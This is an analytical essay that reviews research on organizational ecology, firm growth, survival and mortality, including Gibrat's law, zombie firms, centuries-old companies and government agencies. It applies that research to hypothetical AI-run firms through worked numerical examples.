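The theory infers legitimation from the number of organizations, or density, but some sociologists wanted it measured directly. Carroll answered that nobody can now measure what people took for granted decades or centuries ago, so inferring it from the model is sensible for now. This justifies using density but doesn't show that density tracks acceptance. Hannan and Freeman gave another reason for foundings to rise at first: existing organizations train the people who start new ones. AI-run firms can get that know-how from a template on the first day, but lenders and customers might take years to trust a firm that no person manages. Foundings would rise quickly from the start if know-how had been the main obstacle, but not if trust had.

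Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput also objected in 1991 that hidden differences between organizations could produce the early fall in mortality. Suppose founders start 10 fragile firms and 10 sturdy ones every year, with annual mortality rates of 40% and 5%. The average rate is 22.5% at first. As the fragile firms level off at 25 and the sturdy ones at 200, density rises to 225 and the average rate falls to 8.9%, even though no firm benefits from the presence of the others.

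Hidden differences of this kind can't easily explain the founding results, because the loss of fragile firms gives nobody a reason to start a new one. A growing economy could explain them, because it could raise both density and foundings. Hannan and Freeman therefore added measures of wages, output per head, business failures, patents and other conditions to their union equation, and none removed the effect of density. Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence on foundings to be strong. They also report that Hannan still found that mortality falls with age after he allowed for hidden differences, so such differences probably don't fully explain that decline.

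Other critics objected that density gives a workshop with three employees the same weight as General Motors. Carroll agreed that size matters but said that newer tests that accounted for it still found density dependence. Researchers also disagree about which firms to include. The economist Victor Tremblay complained that Carroll and a colleague had counted microbreweries together with mass producers, even though a 5% rise in the price of Budweiser would lead few of its drinkers to switch to expensive ales. Carroll replied that the small brewers used the same ingredients to make the same kind of product and might become serious rivals later. Researchers would likewise have to decide whether to count an AI-run bookkeeping service together with local human accountants.

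Geography also affects the count. Carroll and Hannan argued that ideas cross borders more easily than products do. European car makers, for example, benefited from the spread of car-making abroad but competed mainly with firms in their own country. AI-run firms that sell online would be less protected from foreign competition, so a firm in Lisbon could face rivals from any country as soon as it opened.

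### If founding became a hundred times easier

Suppose a population of AI-run firms follows these invented equations:

foundings per year = a · N^0.5 · exp(−0.00001N²)

yearly mortality per firm = 0.2 · exp(−0.01N + 0.000025N²)

Mortality starts at 20%, falls to a minimum of 7.4% at 200 firms and is back at 20% at 400. A larger a means that founding is easier. The population settles where foundings equal closures:

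| a | Firms | Foundings per year | Yearly mortality | Mean life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 | 18 | 7.6% | 13 years |
| 20 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 5 years |
| 200 | 502 | 361 | 72% | under 17 months |

These are continuous rates, so 72% means that the number of closures in a year equals 72% of the number of firms open at any one time. Many of the firms that close also opened that year, so only about half of those open on 1 January would be gone by the end of December.

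Making founding a hundred times easier roughly doubles the number of firms and multiplies foundings by only 20, because crowding discourages most of the additional founders. Firms' mean lifespan falls by nearly 90%.

Selection would have far more variants to act on in the last population than in the first. Founders would start about 180 firms per decade in the first population and 3,600 in the last. If one new firm in a thousand happened to have settings that halve its mortality, such a firm would appear about every 56 years in the first population and every 3 years in the last.

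Sorting would also be faster. Suppose equal numbers of ordinary firms and durable firms start at the same time, and the durable firms have half the mortality. Durable firms would outnumber ordinary ones three to one after 29 years at the first population's mortality, but after only 3 years at the last population's.

However, each durable firm's chance of lasting five years drops from 83% to 17%, so a useful combination of settings could disappear before anyone copied it. The last population still produces about four times as many durable firms that reach the age of five, because there are more trials.

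This assumes that crowding multiplies every firm's mortality by the same factor, as the standard equation does. Cheap entry could instead add failures mostly unrelated to a firm's traits, such as when a short-lived newcomer happens to undercut a firm at a bad moment. If the additional 64 percentage points of mortality fell equally on both types, durable firms would fail at 68% a year and ordinary ones at 72%. If founders started equal numbers of each, the population would end up 51% durable, compared with 67% if crowding multiplied mortality. Selection would therefore hardly change the population, even though most firms would fail quickly.

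Luck would also mislead anyone looking for a firm to copy. Even if all firms in the last population were identical, about 100 of the 3,600 founded in a decade would last five years. As with Alchian's coin tossers, a founder would learn nothing about the firms' design from their survival.

The figures for the last population are rough even as an illustration. Researchers fit these curves to observed densities, and the curves can give absurd results outside that range. At 700 firms, for example, the mortality equation gives a mean lifespan of less than ten days.

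AI might also make firms cheaper to run, leaving room for more of them. If it took twice as many firms to produce the same familiarity and crowding, the population with a = 200 would settle at about 950 firms with a mean life of 25 months. Cheaper operation would nearly double the number of firms again but lengthen their average life by only about eight months.

### Registrations, employers and one-person firms

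The official American series on business formation cover new businesses of all kinds and do not identify those run by AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) reported 534,947 seasonally adjusted business applications for September 2026. The Bureau expected 29,022 of them, or 5.4%, to lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters. An application is only a request for a tax number, so it is more like one of the thousands of attempts to make cars than a working car maker.

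The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) reports 496,443 business applications that month. Of these, 145,918 had features that often precede hiring, such as coming from a corporation, and 38,235 gave a date for paying first wages. The Bureau expected 28,994 of all the applications to lead to businesses with employees within four quarters, and 39,399 within eight.

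The employer figures for recent years are projections. As of March 2026, the Bureau had actual counts of businesses formed within four quarters only for applications filed up to December 2022. If AI now lets more founders manage without staff, a model based on earlier applicants may overestimate hiring. Recent applications may be a sign of such a change. Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs* (2026), citing *Inc.* magazine, put applications in the first half of 2026 at a record 3.23 million, up 12.1% from a year earlier. Applications that named a date for the first wages fell by 18.6%. More founders may be planning to work alone, but an increase in people registering hobbies and side projects could produce much the same figures. Either way, a 12% increase is far smaller than the hundredfold change in the example.

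Payroll is also a poor test of whether a firm run by software exists, because such a firm could sell to customers for years without an employee and never appear in the employer series. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, uses more suitable data, which follow the owners of tens of millions of businesses without employees and record when those businesses start and stop. Ecologists could use similar data to estimate founding and failure rates for AI-run firms if the records also showed whether a person or an AI made the decisions.

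*Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that people without cofounders started 63% of the corporations formed through Atlas, the payments company Stripe's incorporation service, in the second quarter of 2026 up to the time of the article's writing. These founders may still have employees. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) found a much lower share among startups that use Carta's software, although that share rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. The two companies have different customers, and neither figure describes new firms in general.

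Firms with no staff are harder to count. The number of people running a business alone and earning more than $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stripe data reported in The Peak's *solopreneur businesses are on the rise*. According to Stripe's *The Age of the Solopreneur*, the company can't distinguish such businesses from employers when they sign up, but its data do show that many recent sign-ups are real businesses. The share reaching $1 million in total revenue within a year was about 30% higher for businesses that started in 2025 than for those that started in 2023.

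However, Carey reports that among solo-founded companies on Atlas, median revenue in the first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose by 19%. Founders at the top decile earned 61 times the median in 2025, up from about 34 times four years earlier. Crowding would lower the median firm's revenue, but so would an influx of casual founders who previously wouldn't have started a company. Hidden differences between firms therefore make changes in revenue hard to interpret, as they do with mortality. Carey's figures don't include closures, so they can't show whether easier founding has shortened the lives of these companies.

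## Firm records on size, growth and survival

Yearly records of each firm's sales or employment can show whether the firms that grow also survive, which counts of foundings and failures cannot. Almost all of these records cover human-run firms, from one-person businesses to companies listed on a stock exchange.

### Gibrat's law

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, a firm with 10 employees and a firm with 10,000 are equally likely to grow by 5% in a year, and equally likely to shrink by 20%. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik surveyed about 60 papers on the law in *Gibrat's Law* and found that it holds in some cases but not in others. It fits the largest firms and some service industries best. For example, an early test supported it for the 500 largest American industrial corporations, and a test on Italian firms supported it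 only for firms with more than 45 employees.

The law fails most clearly among small and young firms. *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (Evans, 1987) used data on about 20,000 American manufacturing firms between 1976 and 1982 and found that larger and older firms grew more slowly. *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (Evans, 1987) covered 42,339 firms in 100 manufacturing industries. According to Santarelli and colleagues, growth fell with size in 89% of these industries and with age in 76%. About 33% of the young firms and 15% of the old ones dissolved between 1976 and 1980, or roughly 9.5% and 4% a year.

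Small firms therefore grow faster if they survive but are less likely to survive. These effects can cancel out. For example, if 10% of small firms fail each year and the rest grow by 12%, while 2% of large firms fail and the rest grow by 3%, total employment in each group rises by about 1% a year. Santarelli and colleagues describe a study that counted a failure as growth of −100%. Average growth did not differ significantly between size classes in 60% of the 408 American manufacturing industries studied. The two effects also offset each other in a study of 1,971 Spanish manufacturers.

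Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989), in *The Growth and Failure of U. S. Manufacturing Plants*, followed more than 200,000 plants that opened between 1967 and 1977. Failure rates fell with size and age, and so did the growth rates of the plants that survived. When failures were counted, larger plants had lower expected growth than smaller ones if their owner had only one plant, but higher expected growth if their owner had several. An owner of many AI-run firms might resemble a multiplant company, since she can move money to the firms that do well.

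Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013) argued in *Who Creates Jobs?* that small American firms grew faster than large ones largely because many of them were young. Among firms of the same age, there was no systematic relationship between size and growth. Age therefore matters in any early comparison between AI-run and human-run firms. Nearly all AI-run firms will be young at first, so they will probably show fast growth and high mortality even if AI contributes to neither.

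### Why young firms fail more often

The British bank Barclays has unusually complete records of young firms. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011), in *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, followed a random sample of businesses in England and Wales that opened a Barclays account in the spring of 2004. Half of them sold less than £40,000 in their first year, too little for many official registers to include them.

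| Year of trading | Firms with sales records | Decline from previous year | Median yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,192 | – | £39,276 |
| 2 | 3,878 | 25% | £46,260 |
| 3 | 3,092 | 20% | £49,627 |
| 4 | 2,575 | 17% | £53,962 |
| 5 | 2,184 | 15% | £52,443 |
| 6 | 1,867 | 15% | £48,775 |

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called the high failure rate of new organizations the liability of newness. The usual explanation is that new firms have not yet acquired skills or built relationships with customers and suppliers. An AI-run firm copied from a template would still need to build those relationships.

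The economist Boyan Jovanovic proposed instead that founders learn how efficient their firms are only by trading. Those who find their firm inefficient close it, so the survivors are more efficient on average even if no firm has improved. As Hopenhayn notes, this model predicts that failure rates and the variability of growth both fall with age, and many studies have found this. Exact copies of one AI-run firm would have less to learn, because the older copies' results would already show how efficient the design is.

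Failure rates can also fall with age even if firms are equal in quality and learn nothing. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) derives this from a model in which firms grow randomly and close when they become too small to operate. Suppose every firm starts with two units of cash and has an even chance of gaining or losing one unit each month. A quarter of the firms are bankrupt after two months. Of the rest, one in six fails in the following two months, and one in eight of those remaining fails in the two months after that. Older firms are safer only because those still open have, on average, more cash than they started with. On this account, identical AI-run firms would also fail more often when young if they started with little money.

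Some firms are least likely to fail just after they open, while they still have their founders' money to spend. Sociologists call the later rise in failures the liability of adolescence. In the Barclays sample, exit rates among firms with above-median first-year sales peaked about two years after they opened. The smallest firms had no such early period of low risk, presumably because they had so little money to lose.

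Other theories predict that mortality rises again in old age. An old firm may accumulate rules that slow it down (senescence), or keep getting better at something that customers no longer want (obsolescence). Model upgrades from a supplier might protect an AI-run firm from some kinds of obsolescence, but would not help if the firm's customers had disappeared.

### Half-lives of listed companies

Among listed companies, age makes little difference to the risk of disappearing. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (*The mortality of companies*, 2015) studied 26,561 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. The yearly risk of dying was roughly constant at about 6%, or a little higher by some estimates. At that rate, half of any group of companies would be gone after 10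 to 12 years (the half-life), whatever their age at the start. Companies disappeared somewhat less often in their first few years on the market, perhaps because selling shares had brought in cash and because weak firms rarely get listed.

British data are compatible with a similar figure. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived for 70 years after 1948, which would correspond to a half-life of about 11 years if the hazard had been constant. A single survival figure cannot show whether the hazard was constant.

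A constant hazard is a problem for the argument that selection favors durable firms. If companies had large, lasting differences in durability, the hazard should fall with age because the fragile companies would disappear first. Suppose half of a group has a hazard of 3% a year and the other half 9%. The average is 6% at first but falls to 4.4% after 20 years and 3.5% after 40. The absence of a clear decline suggests that listed companies differ less in durability than in this example, or that aging makes them more fragile and offsets the effect. Daepp and colleagues saw signs that more companies last extremely long than a constant hazard would predict, so a durable minority may exist.

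Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the disappearances among listed companies, compared with 4.5% for bankruptcy and 3.5% for liquidation. Another 15.2% had left the stock market and may have stayed in business. Acquisitions are also common among startups. *Startups and Stanford University* (2017) reports that about a third of the startups in its sample had ceased operating and a quarter had been bought, on average 7.8 years after their founding.

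With a hazard of 5.8% a year, the half-life of a listed company is about 12 years. If nobody could buy the company and its other risks stayed the same, its half-life would rise to about 22 years. If it could still be bought but could never go bankrupt or into liquidation, its half-life would be only 13 years. The calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because some companies find a buyer just before they would have failed. Still, an AI-run firm with no owner able to sell it would avoid the most common way listed companies disappear.

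Whether an acquisition counts as a death depends on whether one is tracking organizations or their traits. The buyer may keep the acquired firm's routines, staff and customers, so that many of its traits continue after the organization ends. The buyer of an AI-run firm could copy the firm's instructions into a hundred other firms on the day of the purchase, and a business register would still record the acquired firm as dead even though its traits had spread.

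### Growth that helps and growth that harms

Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2013) compared new firms to gamblers in a study of 6,247 start-ups. Each founder arrives with some chips, wins and loses largely by chance, and leaves when the chips run out or when she no longer wants to risk the rest. If this is right, growth should be nearly random, but survival should depend on how much money a firm has left. This is the logic of Dutta and Radner's ruin formula, applied to firms with very little money.

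To test whether growth was random, Coad and colleagues took the 2,184 firms that had lasted five years and recorded whether each firm's sales growth was above or below the median in each of the four yearly changes. If growth were random, each of the sixteen possible paths would occur 6.25% of the time. The actual frequencies ranged from about 5% to 8%. The paper describes all sixteen as significantly different from 6.25%, but its calculation greatly understates the margin of error. Fourteen of the sixteen fall within the correct margin, which is about one percentage point in either direction. A firm's past growth therefore did little to predict its future growth.

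Past growth helped predict survival. About a quarter of the firms with below-median growth every year closed during the sixth year, compared with about 6% of those with above-median growth every year. Recent growth mattered most. Firms with two good years followed by two bad ones had an exit rate of about 26%, compared with about 9% for firms with the reverse order.

Growth also predicted survival among firms with the same current sales. Coad and colleagues thought this conflicted with the gambling model, in which two players with equal stacks are equally likely to survive, whatever their earlier wins and losses. But a firm that has been growing may have more cash than a shrinking firm with the same sales. The bank's other data are consistent with this explanation, since firms with erratic monthly sales or unauthorized overdrafts were more likely to close.

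Firms may also close because their owners lose hope. An owner whose sales have fallen for two years may take a job elsewhere while her firm is still solvent. An AI-run firm with no owner who needs an income would lack this reason to close, so the Barclays exit rates may overstate how soon such a firm would close after a bad year.

Some figures make growth look more protective than it is. Coad and colleagues cite a 1989 study of new American firms with one to four employees. Of the firms that never added a worker, 26% survived six years, compared with 65% of those that added at least one. But firms that closed early had little time to hire, so the group that hired would include fewer early failures even if hiring had no effect on survival.

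Expanding early can endanger a firm. Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, examined 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. They defined scaling as committing resources to expanding the customer base, and dated its start to a startup's first job posting for a manager or salesperson. Startups that began scaling within 6 to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Lee and Kim found no evidence that these startups were more likely to end in a profitable sale or a stock-market listing, which might have justified the risk.

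The association was especially strong for platform companies, although investors often urge such companies to expand before rivals can copy them. The Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup* explains that early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, in which a firm shows customers two versions of a product and compares the results. A firm that expands before testing may commit itself to a product that few people want.

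Lee and Kim's result is compatible with the Barclays data because the two studies measure different things. Rising sales can add to a firm's reserves, but hiring a sales team before the sales arrive uses up those reserves. A firm designed to seek growth will to some extent both increase its sales and hire ahead of them. Suppose an AI-run firm has €50,000 and earns €2,000 a month. If it spends only its monthly earnings on advertising, a failed campaign costs it a month's income. If it spends €45,000 on a campaign that fails, a few bad months could force it to close.

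An AI-run firm might expand with less commitment. It can rent computing power by the hour and stop when orders fall, while a human-run firm has to dismiss people. It could also run many tests at once before it expanded. But it could commit to more advertising, stock and servers in a day than a human sales team could in a year. Lee and Kim's measure would not detect such spending, because a firm without staff would not advertise for managers.

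### How strongly markets reward better firms

The mathematical models left open how much a firm's performance affects its growth. Among human-run firms the effect is small. Economists usually describe it with R², the share of the variation in growth explained by known characteristics. Coad and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Coad in which values above 0.15 were unusual, so at least 85% of the variation typically goes unexplained. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and their co-authors also found only weak links between manufacturers' productivity or profitability and their later growth.

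*Firm Growth*, a survey of the field, concludes that a random process approximates growth well and that fast growth seldom persists. A few firms grow or shrink a great deal, while most hardly change in size. Growth also does not become easier to predict as firms age. *New Venture Survival and Growth* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2013) found that the share of the variation in growth that could be explained fell in the years after start-up.

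*Firm Growth and the Illusion of Randomness* contests this emphasis on chance, and Coad and colleagues wrote a reply to it. A low R² does not prove that growth is mostly luck, because good decisions that no dataset records look like luck, and errors in measuring productivity also lower R². Researchers could record many of these decisions in AI-run firms, so they might explain more of the variation in growth even if markets worked the same way.

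A weak link can still produce substantial selection over time. If a heritable trait accounts for a share R² of the variation in yearly growth, the Price equation implies that

yearly shift in the trait's average = √R² × (standard deviation of growth),

where the average is weighted by firm size and the shift is in standard deviations of the trait. Suppose growth rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the trait accounts for 4% of their variation. The average then shifts by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations a year, so a shift of one full standard deviation takes about 17 years if firms stay as varied as before. A trait that explained all differences in growth would need a little over three years. Explaining 4% of the variation therefore gives a fifth of the maximum speed, not a twenty-fifth. But the R² in published studies usually combines many characteristics, and a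 new firm could not inherit all of them, so the effect of any one trait is probably smaller.

Market selection is clearer when firms close. In a 2011 survey of productivity research, the economist Chad Syverson reported that less productive businesses are more likely to close across many countries and industries. But Baily (1992) observed that closures were very frequent even among high-productivity American plants, and warned that a closure can be a sign of success as well as failure, since a company may close a good plant because it has built a better one.

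Mergers may also shift resources toward better firms. *Bankruptcy risk model and empirical tests* (2010) cites a finding that in more than two thirds of mergers since 1973, the buyer had a higher Tobin's Q than the company it bought. Tobin's Q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, so a high value suggests investors think the company uses its assets well. If the ratio played no role, the buyer would have the higher value about half the time. But investors can overvalue a company, which can then buy others with its overpriced shares.

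### Size, quality and chance

Larger firms survive longer in nearly all of these records, but size may not be the reason. Size could help because a large firm can absorb a loss that would close a small one. Alternatively, a founder with a good idea can raise more money and start larger, but her firm might have lasted as long with less. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the market tended to last longer, which fits either explanation.

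Falling sales are equally ambiguous. They can cause a firm to close, but an owner who has already decided to close will turn away orders and stop advertising, so her sales will fall first. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as the founder's education or the firm's industry, but not for the quality of an idea or an owner's private plans. The same problem affects Lee and Kim's result, because founders choose when to scale, and those who scale early may also be more reckless in other ways.

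Copies of an AI-run firm would allow a better experiment. An owner could start 400 firms from identical files in the same market, giving a random half €5,000 each and the others €20,000 each. Because the firms would share a design, differences in its quality could not explain a gap in survival. If 50% of the poorer firms and 65% of the richer ones were still open after a year, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The owner could also order a random selection of the firms to expand early. The firms would have to serve separate customers, since otherwise a rich firm might survive by driving a poor one out of business.

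### Traits that selection would favor

In the records, firms are more likely to survive if they start with ample resources, have steady income and stay out of unplanned debt. Firms with growing sales are also more likely to survive, at least if that growth does not depend on large commitments made too early. An AI-run firm programmed to expand as fast as possible would probably fail sooner than one that paid for its expansion from earnings. But if fast expansion attracted more money from investors, fast-expanding firms could still become common, because investors would keep funding new ones to replace those that failed.

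Firms large enough to attract buyers would survive considerably longer if they stayed independent. Santarelli and colleagues describe a study of British companies in which the smallest had the highest exit rates, but the smallest and the largest were the least likely to be taken over. A medium-sized AI-run firm would therefore gain the most from a clause that prevents its sale.

A firm has to avoid being among the least efficient, but being among the most efficient brings only modestly faster growth. Selection this weak would allow many traits to persist that do nothing for customers or owners, including a rule against paying dividends or a procedure that delays closure. Such a trait would have to cost the firm little, and it could spread if it also kept more cash in the firm.

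## Records of organizations that last without growing or performing

If markets reward good performance only weakly, some organizations should last a long time without growing or earning much. Family inns, unprofitable listed companies and government agencies have all done so, for different reasons, only some of which would apply to an AI-run firm.

### Firms that are centuries old

In 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries. Japan had 3,146 of them, or 56% (Taipei Times, 2015), followed by Germany with 837, the Netherlands with 222 and France with 196.

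Other counts of old Japanese firms are lower. Funabashi's *Businesses Made in Nippon* estimates that about 20,000 of Japan's 1.24 million businesses are at least a century old and about 1,200 are at least two centuries old. The Asia Business Daily's *As Expected of the Land of Artisans* puts the number over 200 years old at 1,813. Researchers may disagree about whether a shop that changed owners or trades is still the same firm, and many founding dates come from the firms themselves.

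The oldest firms mostly sell things for which demand has changed slowly. ISB, the Indian School of Business, lists two inns founded in 705 and 718, a maker of religious goods from 885, a confectioner from 1000 and a sake brewer from 1141. According to Funabashi, most old Japanese firms have stayed within a single clan. The English Farm, a language-teaching site, says families often adopted an heir from outside. Adoption let a family choose a capable manager and keep the firm. An AI-run firm would not need an heir to manage it, but somebody would still have to inherit the shares.

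Even very old firms can get into trouble with debt. The temple builder Kongō Gumi, which dates its founding to 578, borrowed heavily during Japan's property boom of the 1980s. In 2006 it became a subsidiary of a larger construction group.

In *The Living Company* (1997), Arie de Geus, a former planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, drew on a Shell study of about thirty long-lived companies. He thought such companies shared four traits: they financed themselves cautiously, noticed changes in the world around them early, had employees who identified with the company, and tolerated experiments at the edges of the business. He approved of these self-perpetuating organizations, which he thought treated profit as a means and their own continuation as the purpose.

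### Why lists of survivors mislead

The Shell study covered only companies that had already survived, so it couldn't show whether failed companies had the same four traits. The traits also didn't guarantee survival afterwards. Kodak and Hudson's Bay were both in the study, but Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 and Hudson's Bay closed its stores in 2025.

Luck alone can produce very old firms. Suppose 100,000 identical firms open in the same year and each has a 6% chance of closing in any year, which is roughly the rate among listed American companies. After a century,

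100,000 × 0.94¹⁰⁰ ≈ 205

of them are still open. If families owned 80% of the original firms, they own about 164 of the survivors. A researcher who visited only the survivors might conclude that family ownership helps firms last. But families also owned about 79,800 of the firms that closed, which is again 80%.

However, this kind of luck can't explain the oldest Japanese firms. If every firm had a 6% yearly risk and founders had started similar numbers of firms in each century, only about 4 of the 1,813 firms over 200 years old would be over 300. The Asia Business Daily counts 889, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.7%, unless founders started hundreds of times more firms in the seventeenth century than in the eighteenth. Even if half of the claimed dates are wrong, some of these firms have probably been much safer than ordinary companies.

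That safety may come from a firm's trade or location instead of its management. An inn beside a hot spring keeps its main attraction even if the family runs it badly. The English Farm also cites the economist David Weinstein's view that business failures are as common in Japan as elsewhere. If he is right, Japanese firms in general are no more durable than firms elsewhere, and the explanation for long survival has to concern a minority of them.

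Survival looks rarer in studies that include organizations that no longer exist. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, collected counts from populations that researchers had followed from near their beginnings. Of 1,017 Irish newspapers published between 1800 and 1975, 897 had disappeared by the end of the period. In Argentina, 1,346 of 1,457 newspapers disappeared between 1800 and 1900.

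Researchers can also use such records to test whether de Geus's traits are linked to survival. The evidence supports cautious finance, since new British firms with unauthorized overdrafts were more likely to close. The other three traits are hard to test because observers tend to judge them after they know whether the company survived. For example, they can easily call a company sensitive to its environment because it survived a war, or complacent because it didn't.

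### Old firms and growth

According to TroyWiki's *Oldest companies*, 89% of companies more than 100 years old employ fewer than 300 people. The page is a copy of a Wikipedia list that carries a warning to check claims about age. The figure might suggest that staying small helps a firm last.

The comparison with other firms suggests otherwise. In most rich countries, fewer than 1% of firms have 300 or more employees. If 11% of century-old firms are that large, century-old firms are more than ten times as likely as firms in general to be that size. Growth may have helped them survive, or they may simply have had more time to grow.

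A firm that starts with 5 employees and grows by 3% a year has about 96 after one century and more than 1,800 after two. Most old firms must therefore have grown more slowly than this or shrunk again after growing. Long life seems compatible with modest growth, but keeping an AI-run firm small would not by itself make it last.

Large companies often lose their position. Only 71 of the companies on the first Fortune 500 list in 1955 were still on it in 2008, according to a count by the business consultant Jim Collins cited in the Taipei Times. However, a company can leave the list without closing.

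### Permanently failing organizations

An organization can also last because people need it to, even if it performs badly. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), Meyer and Zucker distinguished performance from persistence and disputed the view that efficient organizations continually replace inefficient ones. A permanently failing organization lasts for years while performing poorly by its stated goals.

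Their explanation starts from a conflict between owners, who want a return on their money, and the employees, suppliers, customers and local officials who want the organization to continue. The conflict hardly matters while the organization does well. When returns fall, owners want to move their money elsewhere, and the people who depend on the organization begin to defend it. They may be able to prevent closure while opposing the reforms that would restore profits, so the organization survives but performs poorly.

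Suppose a factory earns 2% a year on $50 million of capital, and its owners could earn 8% elsewhere. If they closed it and reinvested all the capital, they would earn $3 million more a year. If its 600 workers would each earn $10,000 a year less in their next jobs, they would lose a total of $6 million a year. The workers would lose twice as much as the owners would gain, so they may accept lower wages, strike or lobby the government to keep the factory open.

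Workers at the Rath Packing Company, a meatpacker in Waterloo, Iowa, gave up part of their pay and acquired a majority of the shares in 1980 to save their jobs. The company went bankrupt in 1983 and closed in 1985. In Los Angeles, the Hearst Corporation kept publishing the *Herald Examiner* until closing it in 1989, although a strike in 1967 had badly damaged the newspaper.

"Permanently" is therefore too strong for these two cases, because support from workers or a patient owner delayed closure but didn't prevent it. Whether an organization is "failing" also depends on whose goals one judges it by. Rath disappointed investors, but it paid wages for five more years in a town that needed them. The delay matters for selection because an organization that lasts longer has more time to be copied.

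### Owners who accept low returns

Small firms can last in the same way without any conflict, because the owner is also the person who depends on the firm. Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997) asked in *Survival of the fittest?* why some firms survive while others with equal economic performance close. They argued that each firm has its own threshold, the lowest performance at which its owner will continue.

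A study of 1,547 American entrepreneurs with new businesses tested a model in which owners give up a business when its performance falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on what the owner could earn elsewhere, how much she enjoys running her own business and how hard it would be to change occupation. As the model predicted, firms with low thresholds could survive despite comparatively poor performance.

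Suppose two cafés each bring their owners $30,000 a year. One owner is an accountant who could earn $70,000 in an office, and the other could earn $28,000 in somebody else's café. The accountant is more likely to close her café, even though both bring in the same income. But she may stay open if she loves the work.

An owner's abilities can therefore affect survival in two opposite ways. Education might help her run a better café, but it also gives her better alternatives, which might lead her to close it. Finding no link between education and survival therefore wouldn't show that education made no difference to performance.

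### Zombie firms

Larger companies may depend on patient lenders to survive. Economists call a company a zombie firm if it stays unprofitable for a long time without going bankrupt or finding a buyer. In *Corporate zombies*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Banerjee and Hofmann (2020) examined almost 32,000 listed companies in 14 advanced economies. They counted a company as a zombie if, for two years, its earnings before interest and tax didn't cover its interest payments and its market value relative to its assets was low for its sector. The market-value condition excludes young companies that investors expect to become profitable.

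By this definition, the share of zombies rose from about 4% of listed companies in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. Banerjee and Hofmann put the share at more than 17% in a later summary, *The Rise of Corporate Zombies*, in Economic Policy. In 2017, zombies accounted for only 5% of jobs and 8% of capital in listed companies, so the average zombie had about 30% as many employees as the average non-zombie.

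Zombie companies became more common even though they were unprofitable and were losing assets and staff. They were also less productive and invested less than other companies.

Few companies stay zombies forever. About 25% of those that had become zombies since the mid-1980s had left the market through bankruptcy or takeover, and about 60% had recovered at some point. But recovered companies remained weak. In 2017 they had a 17% chance of becoming zombies again the following year, three times the chance for a company that had never been one. After about five years, a zombie was roughly 7 percentage points more likely to have left the market than another company, which is a small difference given that zombies can't pay their interest out of earnings.

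Banks have a reason to keep such companies alive. A bank that lets a borrower fail has to record the loss, which may push the bank below the capital its regulator requires. It can postpone recording the loss by lending the borrower enough to pay what it owes. Earlier research had linked Japan's zombies in the 1990s to weak banks that did this. *The rise of zombie firms* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2018) found that low interest rates also help weak companies survive, because they reduce the pressure to restructure or close.

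The link with interest rates makes zombie survival harder to interpret. If rates fall, a company can stop counting as a zombie without any improvement in its business, because it has less interest to cover. A firm without debt can't count as a zombie, however little it earns. An AI-run firm that had no loans and slowly spent its founder's money would therefore not appear in official counts.

### Government agencies

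Government agencies don't have to make a profit, so they show how long organizations last when customers can't put them out of business. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) compared American federal agencies in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 agencies in his sample that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. The 15% loss corresponds to a yearly risk of disappearing of about 0.3%.

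Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. An agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would appear in neither of the two lists he compared. He also included only agencies within the executive departments, and these may be safer than independent agencies. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection favored continuity, but later writers often cited him as showing that agencies never die.

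Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) corrected the sample by following every agency created between 1946 and 1997 that met his criteria, including the short-lived ones. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies (59%) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, although Lewis's article prints 62%. His records cover about 6,550 agency-years, so an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 3.8%. That is more than ten times the risk Kaufman's sample implies and not far below the 6% for listed companies.

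Part of the difference comes from how they defined death. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only if it had disappeared completely. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, closed at the end of 1995 after 107 years. Its staff had fallen from 600 to 302 in a year, according to Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011). But Congress created a new board to carry out its remaining functions.

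Agencies usually seem to end through transfers like this. Glor describes a study by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood of 2,245 changes in the federal bureaucracy between 1933 and 1982. In 14% of the changes an organization ended outright, and in 49% one organization succeeded another. Federal agencies do end, but their functions are much harder to end. The same could be true of AI-run firms, since an owner can close a company and load its instructions into a new one.

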